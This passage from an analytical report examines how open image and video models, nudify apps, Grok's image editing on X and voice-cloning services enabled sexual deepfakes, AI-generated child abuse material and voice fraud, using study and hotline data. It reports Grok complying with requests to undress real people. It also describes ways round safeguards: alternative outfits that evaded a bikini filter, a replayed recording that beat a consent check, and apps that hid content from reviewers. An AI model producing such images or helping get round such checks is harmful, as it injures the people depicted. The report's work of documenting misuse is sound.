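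The comparison test works better but is incomplete, because nobody can count the pictures people make on their own computers and there is no comparable count of abuse for DALL-E 2. Two later studies offer indirect evidence, one from sites where people share altered models and the other from a forum where they post the results.

### Nearly 35,000 deepfake models

Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, searched Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site that hosts AI models of all kinds. On Civitai they found 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. Nearly all were intended to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person, usually named in the variant's title. Their creators had tagged 80% as LoRA files. The subjects included little-known people, one of whom had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

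Many creators reported using as few as 20 photographs of the person. One online tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, an amount available on consumer machines. The researchers took these figures from model descriptions and tutorials and, for ethical reasons, did not generate any images themselves. The figures are a fair guide to what hobbyists believed they needed, but 20 photographs may well produce worse results than the 200 or so used for some of the most popular variants.

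The often-quoted finding that 96% of the models depict women comes from a smaller set. Among variants that met a minimum level of use, the researchers hand-labelled those of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open model from Black Forest Labs. They found 2,083 deepfake models, of which 2,008 depicted women. Tags in the larger collection also skew female, with 6,883 variants tagged "female" and 99 tagged "male", but most variants had neither tag.

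Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the 34,439 variants. One account had uploaded 975 of them, and about half had uploaded just one each. Downloads averaged about 5,300 per uploader. Few people needed the skill or hardware to train a model, because the rest could use what those few had shared. In the formula for harmful successes, *a* (the share of willing people with access) therefore depends heavily on whether someone has already trained a model and posted it.

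The numbers of variants and downloads don't measure harm. One person may download dozens of variants but use few of them, while another may make thousands of pictures with one. Creators had tagged 14.5% of the variants "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai prohibits sexual depictions of real people, so creators have a reason to avoid such words. Some of the remaining variants surely served harmless purposes, but the researchers could not tell how many.

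Uploads of deepfake models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Open weights had been available for two years by August, and LoRA for three, so wider access alone does not explain the jump. Flux produced better pictures than earlier open models, and its design also made fine-tuning easier. Hawkins and colleagues think easier fine-tuning was the main reason for the growth. That is plausible, but both improvements came with the same release, so the upload dates cannot separate their effects.

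Users quickly took to Flux for making deepfakes. Deepfake models made up 29% of the Flux variants the researchers assessed, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants. On Civitai, the Flux deepfake models had about 722,000 downloads within months of Flux's release, nearly as many as the 759,000 for the Stable Diffusion deepfake models in the same sample. Better quality evidently matters to people who already have unrestricted tools, even if offenders who fear detection will not give up their privacy to get it.

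Where people share their models also seems to matter. Deepfake models made up 11% of the sampled Stable Diffusion variants on Civitai and 0.3% on Hugging Face. Hugging Face forbids content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, while Civitai's rules did not rule out deepfake models if the sample pictures were not sexual. But the two sites attract different users, and the researchers applied different filters to each, so the gap does not measure the stricter rule's effect.

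### What people made with them

Cui and colleagues collected the archived threads of 4chan's *Adult Requests* board for 41 days, from 27 January to 8 March 2026, and identified 24,105 sexual fakes of real people, of which 15,902 were images and 8,203 were videos. They used software to sort the images. They also checked a random sample of 200 videos and, because over 98% were AI-generated sexual content, included all the videos in the total.

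They then used a commercial detector to estimate which model had produced each item. Models of the Stable Diffusion family accounted for about 42% of the images and Flux for another 15%. Two open models from Chinese companies, Alibaba's Wan and Tencent's Hunyuan, accounted for 66.5% and 7.3% of the videos. The image percentages exclude 2,363 photographs in which AI had altered only the clothing, because the detector tends to mistake such pictures for real ones. Undressing is a standard feature of commercial nudify services, so the figures may understate how much of the board's output came from those services.

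Open models clearly supplied much of this material, including most of the videos, but the board is not a representative sample of misuse. Its volunteers make pictures for others on request, which suits people who run models at home. People satisfied with a nudify service, or with a hosted product that does not refuse, have little reason to ask a stranger on 4chan.

The same caution applies to the study's comparison with earlier research. Cui and colleagues report that 55.8% of the material depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies, which they describe as a significant shift in who is targeted. But the earlier research drew largely on sources devoted to celebrities. MrDeepFakes, the best-known marketplace, allowed only celebrity targets, and Hawkins and colleagues found their models through the "Celebrity" tag. Nobody had measured the 4chan board before,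 so much of the gap could come from where researchers looked. Cui and colleagues partly concede this, arguing that earlier work overlooked private victims because content about them rarely spreads. Their celebrity classifier was also only 88% accurate on 100 hand-labelled images.

There are still reasons to think some of the change is real. Training a LoRA on a person took about 20 clear photographs, which are easy to find for an actress and harder to find for a classmate. By 2026 a single photograph was enough for some open image models and for video models that animate a still picture. The content on the board fits this account. Private people made up 60% of the targets in videos and 53% in images. SDXL, the Stable Diffusion model with many ready-made celebrity LoRAs, produced 36% of the celebrity images but only 18% of the others. The one-photograph method only saves effort when the target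 is a film star, but it is closer to a capability jump when the target has three pictures online, because even an expert would have struggled to get a convincing result from so few before.

Skill still matters. Most people who post requests on the board cannot make the images themselves and depend on a small group of producers they call "wizards". The most prolific produced 780 items. Graphics memory is also a barrier. SDXL needs about 8 gigabytes and Wan 2.1 about 24, which Cui and colleagues consider out of reach for many users. A requester needs only a photograph and someone willing to help. Requests for fakes of private people outnumbered requests for fakes of celebrities nearly three to one.

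The study also provides some evidence about what happens when hosts withdraw access to models. Users of the board shared 4,216 working links to fine-tuned models, and the publishers of 1,451 of those models described them as sexual. Almost all of the sexual models were on one public archive, which had nearly always obtained them from Hugging Face or Civitai. The original host had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, yet people could still download them. Deletion failed to keep these models from the board's users, but a study of the board cannot show whether it worked better on casual users.

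### The arrival of video

The IWF's analysts saw their first AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in early 2024. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* describes these as adult pornography with the face of a known victim added. A fully synthetic video followed soon after, but it looked more like a choppy series of photographs than a video. A year later, realistic videos had become common.

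Hosted and open models reached realistic video at different times. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Video Diffusion, which made clips of a few seconds, in November 2023. OpenAI showed its much more capable hosted model Sora in February 2024 and opened it to paying customers in December. Tencent published the weights of HunyuanVideo the same month, and Alibaba published those of Wan 2.1 in February 2025.

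The hotline's counts can be set against these dates. It assessed 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The Japan Times (2025) reported its figures for the first half of each year, and subtraction gives the second half:

| Period | AI-generated abuse videos |
|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 2 |
| July–December 2024 | 11 |
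| January–June 2025 | 1,286 |
| July–December 2025 | 2,157 |

The count was almost zero throughout 2024, although an open video model with poor results was available all year and a hosted model could make realistic video from February. The count rose only when open models could make realistic video. If Sora's demonstration marks the capability jump, the rise came ten to twelve months later.

However, nobody outside OpenAI could test what Sora would have produced without its safeguards, and a model that can animate a street scene may not have learned to depict abuse. Wan's developers reported removing inappropriate material from its training data, and users then fine-tuned the model to make sexual videos. This suggests that open weights and a general ability to make realistic video were enough to make such videos possible. Users would usually have been unable to fine-tune a hosted model of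 the same quality in this way.

### How much of the increase is real

An increase from 13 to 3,443 is 265-fold, but the ratio means little because the starting number is so small. If analysts had found one more web page with 13 videos in 2024, the increase would have been about 130-fold. The additional 3,430 videos are a better measure, and they have several possible causes besides the new open models.

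One is that people who used to make still images switched to video. The IWF's analysts have seen this happen, although the organisation doesn't record it. Its totals allow a rough check. It assessed 15,036 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025 together, of which 8,029 were from 2025. That leaves 7,007 for 2024, and subtracting each year's videos gives the stills:

| Realistic AI-generated abuse material | 2024 | 2025 |
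|---|---|---|
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 |
| Total | 7,007 | 8,029 |

The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives the same count of 4,586. An earlier edition of the IWF's statistics gives a slightly higher total for 2024, 7,063, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. Stills fell by about a third while the total rose by only about a seventh, which suggests at least a partial change of format.

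The share of the rise in video that this could explain depends on how many stills a maker gives up for each video. If each video replaced one still, the 2,408 missing stills would account for 70% of the additional videos. But video takes far more computing. Cui and colleagues calculate that a clip from one of the Wan models costs a paying customer about 17 times as much as an image. At that ratio, the money for 2,408 stills would buy about 140 clips, or 4% of the increase. Neither percentage is an estimate, because people who run models at home do not pay by the clip, but the range is too wide to tell from the fall in stills how much of the rise this explains.

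The number of still images also rose again. The hotline found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The IWF's own figure for 2025 is slightly higher, at 4,586. If makers of still images did move to video in 2025, either many went back or others took their place.

Labelling could have contributed to the dip. The hotline's analysts record an item as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this, and the IWF warns that they may mistake realistic AI images for photographs. In 2025 they noticed that many fakes no longer looked glossy and instead resembled ordinary, badly lit snapshots. The hotline may therefore have counted some of the missing stills as real among the 449,298 abuse images it assessed that year.

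Better quality can also raise a count without any increase in production. British law treats realistic images like photographs and puts cruder ones in a separate category of prohibited images, so as the technology improves, material that would have gone into the separate category is counted in the main total instead. This effect is too small to explain the rise in videos. The hotline placed 581 AI-generated items of all kinds in the separate category in 2024. Even if all of them had been videos, which is very unlikely, moving them into the main total would have accounted for only a sixth of the rise.

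A more serious objection is that the hotline's sample is not random. The IWF searches for material as well as receiving reports from the public, and it lists where its analysts search among the influences on the total. Finding a single productive forum can add hundreds of videos. The IWF has not published a count that holds search effort constant, so outsiders cannot tell how large this effect was.

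The number of makers may also have grown far less than the number of videos. Reports containing realistic AI material rose about 2.5-fold, from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025. The 1,286 videos from the first half of 2025 came from no more than 210 web pages. The IWF notes that some creators generate large sets of images of the same child, and it describes one maker of images and videos whom other forum users had thanked more than 3,000 times. The busiest contributor on the 4chan board contributed 780 items, and a video maker that productive could account for more than a fifth of the year's videos.

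Open models could still be a cause even if only a few people made the videos, because each maker could do much more with them than before. But a small number of makers would change which kind of access mattered. The simplest form of the formula assumes one attempt per person, while here a few people with unrestricted tools could make hundreds of videos each. A hosted service might have stopped such a person for a while by closing their account, but nobody could cut off their access to a model on their own machine.

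The 4chan data make it harder to dismiss the rise in video as a product of the hotline's methods. A separate group of researchers, looking mainly at a different kind of victim, found 8,203 sexual videos on 4chan in six weeks. They attributed two-thirds of these to a model that had been public for about a year. They had no earlier count, so their data cannot confirm the size of the increase, but the data do show that by early 2026 people were using open video models to abuse others on a large scale.

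The IWF's evidence on how much skill offenders need is mixed. Its analysts say much of the material they see is made by people with powerful hardware, using methods that can take months to master. They also report numerous websites that produce a sexual video from a single image of a child, without requiring users to install a model or learn any technique.

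## Nudify services and Grok's image editing

Nudify services are apps, websites and bots that turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a sexual image. Many run on open models, and few need their own technique. "Undressing" software relies on inpainting, in which a model fills part of a picture with plausible content. Photoshop offers the same technique as "generative fill". The face-swapping used in apps for joke pictures of friends also works for sexual fakes. The operator of a nudify service makes these techniques easier to use by setting up the model once on a server, so each customer only has to upload a photograph and, usually, pay.

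*Deepfake apps are here and we can't let them run amok* (Schick and Ajder, 2023) describes how early deepfakes required expertise and powerful computers, and how apps removed both requirements by moving the computing off the user's device and adding a simple interface. Apps can therefore widen access a great deal even if the best models don't improve.

### Four steps from photograph to publication

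*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) divides the older way of making and spreading fake sexual images into four steps: finding a capable tool, getting and uploading a photo of the target, generating the fake in private, and distributing it elsewhere. A nudify service mainly eases the first step. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, shortened all four when it began editing pictures on Musk's social network X, formerly Twitter.

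| Step | Nudify service | Grok on X, late December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a tool | The operator supplies the model, the hardware and the interface | The tool is inside the network |
| Obtain a photograph | The user must still find and upload one | The picture is often already on X |
| Generate in private | The user still does this, on the operator's server | Grok posts the result in public |
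| Distribute elsewhere | The user must still do this | Grok's reply is the publication |

Someone who makes a fake on a nudify site can still decide not to show it to anyone. On X, Grok posted its answer in the same thread as the request, often under a picture the victim had posted, so even a user who only wanted to see whether it would work published the result. But a public request also shows which account made it, which should deter anyone who fears being identified.

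### From DeepNude to disguised apps

A desktop program called DeepNude made one-click undressing widely available in June 2019. It kept the face and pose in a woman's photograph and replaced only the clothed part. This is easier than inventing a new scene around the same person, so one picture was enough. The developer withdrew the program within days, after press coverage, but copies continued to circulate. In 2020 Sensity, a company that monitors deepfakes, described a Telegram bot that did the same inside a chat. By then, fakes of about 100,000 women had appeared in public. One-click undressing therefore also predates the open image models of 2022.

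Paid websites reached a much larger audience. Graphika, a network analysis company, found that 24 million people visited undressing sites in September 2023, and that links advertising such services on social media had increased by more than 2,400% since the start of that year (Fortune, 2023). The visitor figure covers a single month and the increase is in advertising, so neither shows how fast the number of fakes grew.

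A few operators often run many of the nudify brands. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) linked several of the biggest sites, including Clothoff and DrawNudes, and traced their finances. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, also describes clusters of operators who share hosting and branding across many web domains. Some accept payment in Telegram Stars, a currency sold through Apple's and Google's app stores, and so avoid the checks that card companies apply. The institute also found more than 600 identical advertisements for nudify tools that ran on Facebook and Instagram in Britain between April and July 2025, although Meta had committed not to promote such apps.

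Revenue estimates vary enormously. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, put the nudify economy at up to $36 million a year. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, estimated in *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) that 135 apps it classed as nudify apps had made $3.9 billion and been downloaded 5.5 billion times. The larger figure includes revenue from every use of those apps. They average about 40 million downloads each, which suggests that many are general photo or video editors that can also undress people, and nobody knows what share of their use was sexual. An earlier count by the same group covered only 38 apps, with 483 million downloads, so the difference between its two totals does not measure growth.

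The watchdog's tests are better evidence about access than its totals. Its staff set up accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy and could download dozens of the apps, with or without parental controls. After Apple and Google removed some of them, the copies already on the test phones still worked, because removing an app from a store keeps new users out but does not shut down the server that makes the pictures.

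In November 2026 WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 linked apps and domains built to pass app-store review. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026), which summarises the investigation, many of them posed as language tutors or workout coaches. Another, a pet-portrait app called Viefur, sold 130 digital coins for about $4. After installation, an app sent a server the user's language, a unique identifier and information about how the user had reached the app. The server's reply determined whether the app showed its harmless version or a hidden page with dozens of pornographic templates, into which users could insert a person from an uploaded picture. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics who investigated the network, thought that one trigger for the hidden page was arriving through one of the network's advertisements on Facebook or Instagram.

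A reviewer who opened such an app directly might therefore see only pet portraits. Customers also largely no longer had to find a tool, the first of the four steps, because the operator advertised to them. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that investigators traced the apps to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology Limited. Apple removed 19 apps, and Meta said it had banned the operator in 2025. The figure of 400 includes both apps and web domains, and doesn't show how many people used them or how many fakes they made.

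### Grok, day by day

Grok could edit photos to undress people, publicly on X, well before the episode that made it notorious. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada dates image generation by Grok's account on X to March 2025 and image editing to about a month later. In May, *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (Maiberg, 2025) reported that anyone could reply to a woman's photograph, ask Grok to remove her clothes, and get back a picture of her in a bikini or lingerie. Grok then began to refuse similar requests, according to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos*, though it may not have refused consistently. A worker on the image generator told the Washington Post that requests to undress people were common from that spring and that Grok complied about 90% of the time (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI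 mission tried to boost users*).

Between 24 and 26 December 2025, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reproduces a complaint about the feature from 24 December and a post by Musk promoting it on the 25th, though many accounts give 29 December as the launch date. The button reached the app first and the website by the 26th, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025). Anyone could alter anyone else's public picture, and PiunikaWeb (2025) noted that X neither notified the person who had posted it nor let them opt out. Users began documenting prohibited images of minors on 25 December, according to PPC Land.

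On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Interest surged that day, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) in the New York Times.

On 2 January 2026, Reuters reviewed public requests to Grok for ten minutes around midday in New York and counted 102 attempts to edit photographs so that the people in them appeared in bikinis (cited in Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*).

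On 6 January, after four days of heavy traffic, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history without mentioning the images.

On 8 or 9 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. The New York Times dates the change to the 8th and most other reports to the 9th, probably because of time zones.

On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. TechSpot noted that the rule also covered paying subscribers. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

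### What the counts measured

Conger and colleagues got the number of images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many. The reporters used one AI model to pick out images of women from 525,000 images posted from 1 to 7 January, and another to judge whether those were sexual. They checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

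The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million overall, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to the often-quoted figure of 23,000.

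With 20,000 images, the sampling error in the 65% is less than one percentage point. The estimate for children rests on far fewer cases, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Both figures depend more on the definition and on how the AI tool classified the images. The CCDH counted realistic images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, in a sexual pose or situation, or with sexual fluids. It did not examine the prompts. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the total therefore mixes edited photographs of real people with pictures made from text alone. The total also includes images of people who consented. By early January, a sizeable part of the visible feed came from adult performers who asked Grok to undress them in their own pictures for publicity, according to Indicator, a publication on digital deception.

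The "3 million" figure is therefore not a count of victims or of non-consensual images. The two estimates also cover different things. The CCDH's two extra days added only about 200,000 images, so most of the difference must come from its inclusion of men and children and its broader definition. A third measurement supports the lower figure. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them, of whom 81% presented as women. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 43%, close to the newspaper's 41%.

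The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images, a widely quoted number that Indicator gives as the total for 24 hours and Salvaggio (2026) as an hourly rate. The hourly version must be right, or nearly so, because 1.8 million images in nine days is more than 8,000 an hour.

A few weeks later, Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology made a much narrower count. From 19 February to 27 March 2026 they repeatedly collected the latest public exchanges with Grok, about 2 million conversations, and kept those in which Grok had generated an image. They could retrieve the images for 50,041 conversations. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where a user had explicitly asked for a sexual image of a real person and Grok had complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases the user claimed to be the person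 in the image, and excluding these lowers the share to 2.94%.

| Measurement | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues, 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images |
| CCDH, 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, whether edited or made from text | 65% of images |
| AI Forensics, published 5 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
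| Fontana and colleagues, 19 February–27 March | Explicit requests for sexual images of real people that Grok fulfilled | About 3% of conversations with an image |

The table's figures of 65% and 3% do not show a fall, because the CCDH's figure includes images of invented women in swimsuits and the Delft figure does not. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell.

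Their data do show that the abuse continued after both sets of limits. Cases appeared throughout the five weeks, with one daily peak above 6%. More than half involved a change into a sexualised outfit, such as the bunny suit in the paper's title, but only 5.2% involved swimwear. This is consistent with users getting round a filter aimed at bikinis by asking for other clothes, though nobody has a matching breakdown for early January. Of the 839 users responsible, 170 made more than one such request and accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth.

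### Access, attention or a better model

The increase on X was real. Even if all 311,762 images from the nine days before Musk's posts had been sexual, the cautious estimate of 1.8 million for the next nine would still be almost six times as many. A new capability is an unlikely cause, since Grok had been putting women into bikinis on request since at least May 2025. In July xAI replaced its earlier image model, Aurora, with Grok Imagine, which was better at editing, according to the Canadian privacy commissioner, but that was five months before the surge, so the upgrade alone does not explain the timing. Press accounts from December describe a new button and no new image model, but xAI can update a hosted model without announcing it, so a simultaneous improvement remains possible.

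It is harder to say which change in access mattered. The button had been live for about a week before Musk's posts, and that week falls almost entirely within the quiet nine days. If the button had been enough by itself, the total for those days should have been much higher. The holidays and the staggered rollout may have held use down, but the dates suggest that publicity caused much of the increase. In the formula for harmful successes, jokes about the feature from the network's owner may have raised both the number of people who knew about it and the number willing to try it. The same posts probably would not have had this effect if users had needed to install a separate app and pay. The button and the publicity probably multiplied each other's effects, and we cannot tell from a single episode how much of the increase came from each.

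Grok may also have begun refusing fewer requests. Indicator cites a CNN report that the surge followed a meeting at which Musk was frustrated by restrictions on Grok's image and video generation. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a longer loosening of the rules on sexual material during 2025. Weaker refusals also widen access, so they don't support the capability explanation, but they would mean that the button was not the only change since May. The capture of Venezuela's president also dominated social media in early January and could have brought people to X for unrelated reasons.

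The limits of 8 and 14 January come close to testing what happens when access is withdrawn. Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, which supports the access explanation, but they give no figure for the days after it. Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway as users tired of the joke, which is why Indicator expected the bikini requests to gradually stop.

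The restrictions on X did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still generate sexual images in private. X said that xAI would also block such images of real people in the app, in places where they are illegal, but the Washington Post found that US users could still make them after the announcement. Worldwide downloads of the app between 1 and 19 January were 72% above their December average. Sensor Tower, which measured the downloads, does not know why people installed the app, so it is unclear how many moved there from X to keep making sexual images.

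Grok's public feed may also have made the problem look more exceptional than it was. Axios' *Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags* (2026) observed that X displayed the kind of picture many people may have been creating elsewhere in private. Outsiders could count almost everything Grok posted on X, but hardly anything made on nudify sites. If one in eight of the 24 million people who visited those sites in September 2023 had made a single image, they would have produced 3 million that month. People also made such pictures privately with Google's and OpenAI's chatbots, according to a WIRED report that Indicator cites. The surge on X is therefore much better evidence of how access turns image editing into public harassment than of how many sexual fakes people make. Indicator quotes one person who made fakes in private and complained that so many requests under women's posts would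 ruin Grok for everyone, and that people should keep to private groups.

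## Voice cloning

In January 2023 the start-up ElevenLabs opened a voice-cloning tool to the public, and within a week people were using it to make celebrities appear to read racist speeches. Abuse of Grok's editing button later began about as quickly. OpenAI had built a similar voice tool in late 2022 but did not let the public clone voices with it, which allows a rough comparison.

### From a short recording to a new voice

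The neural speech systems of 2017 mostly produced voices from their training data. *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports that training required about 20 hours of recordings for a model with one voice, or 20 minutes per person for a model with 108. A few systems could learn a new voice after their initial training, but one of them, VoiceLoop, needed tens of minutes of transcribed speech to do it well.

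Arık and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu compared two ways of cloning a voice from a few short clips. Fine-tuning the whole model took up to five minutes and meant storing about 25 million altered numbers for each person. Using a separate network to describe the speaker in 512 numbers took under four seconds and left the main model unchanged. Fine-tuning gave slightly better voices. Companies still sell both kinds of clone, often as "professional" and "instant."

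Four months later, Google researchers described a system of the second kind that needed about five seconds of speech. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, built it from three networks. The first, the speaker encoder, cuts a recording into overlapping windows of 0.8 seconds and turns each window into a list of 256 numbers, or vector. If the vectors are *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the description of the speaker is their average, scaled to length one:

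*e* = (*v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ) / |*v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ|

Google trained the encoder to tell people apart, using 36 million clips from 18,000 speakers. Two recordings of one person should give vectors that point in nearly the same direction, whatever the words, while different people's vectors should point in different directions. The second network takes a text and *e* and produces a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment. The third turns the spectrogram into sound. None of the three needs further training for a new voice, so the user supplies only a clip and a text.

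The clones were recognisable but imperfect. Listeners rated the similarity of pairs of recordings on a scale from 1 to 5. A clone and a real recording of the same person scored an average of 3.28, compared with 4.67 for two real recordings of one person and 2.25 for recordings of two different people of the same gender. Voice-recognition software could also tell clones from the real speakers with an error rate of about 3%. Jia and colleagues concluded that nobody would confuse a clone with the real person, and they offered this as a safety check. But a parent who hears a crying voice on a bad line has to judge it from memory, without the genuine recordings that the software had for comparison.

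| Date | System | Recording of the target | Who could clone a voice with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | VoiceLoop | Tens of minutes, with a transcript | Specialists |
| February 2018 | Baidu's system | A few short clips | The company's researchers |
| June 2018 | Google's system | About 5 seconds | The company's researchers |
| Late 2022 | OpenAI's Voice Engine | 15 seconds | OpenAI's staff, later a few partners |
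| January 2023 | ElevenLabs | 1 minute | Anyone, at first for free |

By 2018, the amount of audio needed was therefore no longer much of an obstacle. ElevenLabs asked for about twelve times as much as Google had used. After 2018, the clones became more convincing, and making one came to require almost no skill. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites an experiment in which commercial tools cloned voices from a few seconds of audio, and the clones fooled people much of the time.

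Public code came well before the easy-to-use website. In mid-2019 Corentin Jemine, a student at the University of Liège, published a free version of Google's design. His program was probably the best known of the early public ones, but using it still required the ability to install research software. The first widely reported fraud took place in March of the same year. According to the Wall Street Journal, the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to criminals because he believed he was speaking to his German boss. The story came from the firm's insurer, and nobody publicly identified the software, so the report is weak evidence that a cloned voice had already worked in a real crime.

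People can now download much better open-weight voice models, which need only seconds of audio to clone a voice. Coqui released XTTS in 2023, and Resemble AI released Chatterbox in 2025. Chatterbox adds an inaudible watermark to its output, but users who run the code themselves can remove that step.

### ElevenLabs' first week

ElevenLabs announced its beta on 23 January 2023, according to Harrison Dupré's *Startup Shocked When 4Chan Immediately Abuses Its Voice-Cloning AI*. Users could sign up quickly, upload a clean recording of a minute or more, and type what the voice should say. Six days later, a batch of clips imitating celebrities' voices appeared on 4chan. Vice described one in which a voice like the actor Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*, and another in which a voice like the commentator Ben Shapiro's made racist remarks about a congresswoman. In a third, a voice like Joe Biden's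 announced that American troops would go to Ukraine.

The next day ElevenLabs wrote on Twitter that most people were using the tool well but that it saw "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases", without naming any. It also asked the public about possible safeguards, including requiring payment details, checking users' full identity and manually reviewing every clone. Vice connected the clips with ElevenLabs because a 4chan post containing many of them also linked to the company's beta.

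ElevenLabs soon restricted voice cloning to paying users. According to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used to make celebrities*, the company found that "free anonymous accounts" had made the malicious clips. Free users could still generate speech in ready-made voices. The company said it could trace every clip to an account, and promised a tool that would let anyone check whether a clip came from its software. It acknowledged that a paywall "won't always prevent abuse", but expected users to think twice once they were less anonymous.

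The finding about free accounts is hard to interpret because ElevenLabs did not say how many of its accounts were free. If 95% were free and paying customers were just as likely to make abusive clips, free users would still have made most of them. The company's reasoning is still plausible, because people posting racist clips as a joke have little reason to pay or identify themselves.

The launch shows that abuse can begin soon after voice cloning becomes free and simple. But access may not have been the only thing that changed, since ElevenLabs also advertised its speech as the most realistic available. Public code had existed for more than three years, but it was harder to use and its output sounded worse, so either easier access or better quality could explain why the 4chan clips did not appear sooner.

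The case also shows how errors enter the databases that researchers use to count AI harms. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Tool Misused for Deepfake Hate Speech and Fraud* lists fraud among the harms in a summary labeled as AI-generated. Vice and PC Gamer described hateful and offensive clips but no fraud.

### After the paywall

ElevenLabs has not published counts of abusive clips from before and after the change, which would directly test what payment achieved. The best-known later case suggests that a small charge does not deter someone with a specific aim. Just before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in a cloned Biden voice saying that their vote would matter in November, not that Tuesday. The security company Pindrop judged ElevenLabs' software the likely source. Paul Carpenter, who made the recording, told NBC News that it took him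 less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar.

Carpenter was a street magician with no technical background. In Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI Election Deepfakes*, Senator Richard Blumenthal cited this to argue that anyone could now do the same, and said the technology had been inconceivable a few years earlier. He was right that it took little skill, but Google had described a working system almost six years before. The call needed only one clone, and its reach came from automated dialling, which is much older than voice cloning. The number of people who can make clones may therefore be a poor guide to the number who hear them. In February 2024 the US communications regulator made AI-generated voices in such calls illegal, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*.

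Payment tells a company something about the customer but nothing about whether the speaker agreed. In March 2025 the American consumer group behind Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* tested that second question on six services:

| Service | Consent check in early 2025 |
|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | The user ticks a box |
| Resemble AI | The user must record live audio, but testers got past this by playing a recording from a computer |
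| Descript | The speaker must read out a specific statement of consent |

NBC Miami reported that the statement Descript requires is hard to fake except with a clone from another service, so a strict company's safeguard depends partly on how strict its competitors are. Four of the six services made a custom clone for free, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). Claburn adds that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name and an email address to open an account. ElevenLabs was not among those four, so two years after its launch it knew more than most of the services about who its paying customers were, but it still knew no more than the least strict ones about whose voice it was copying.

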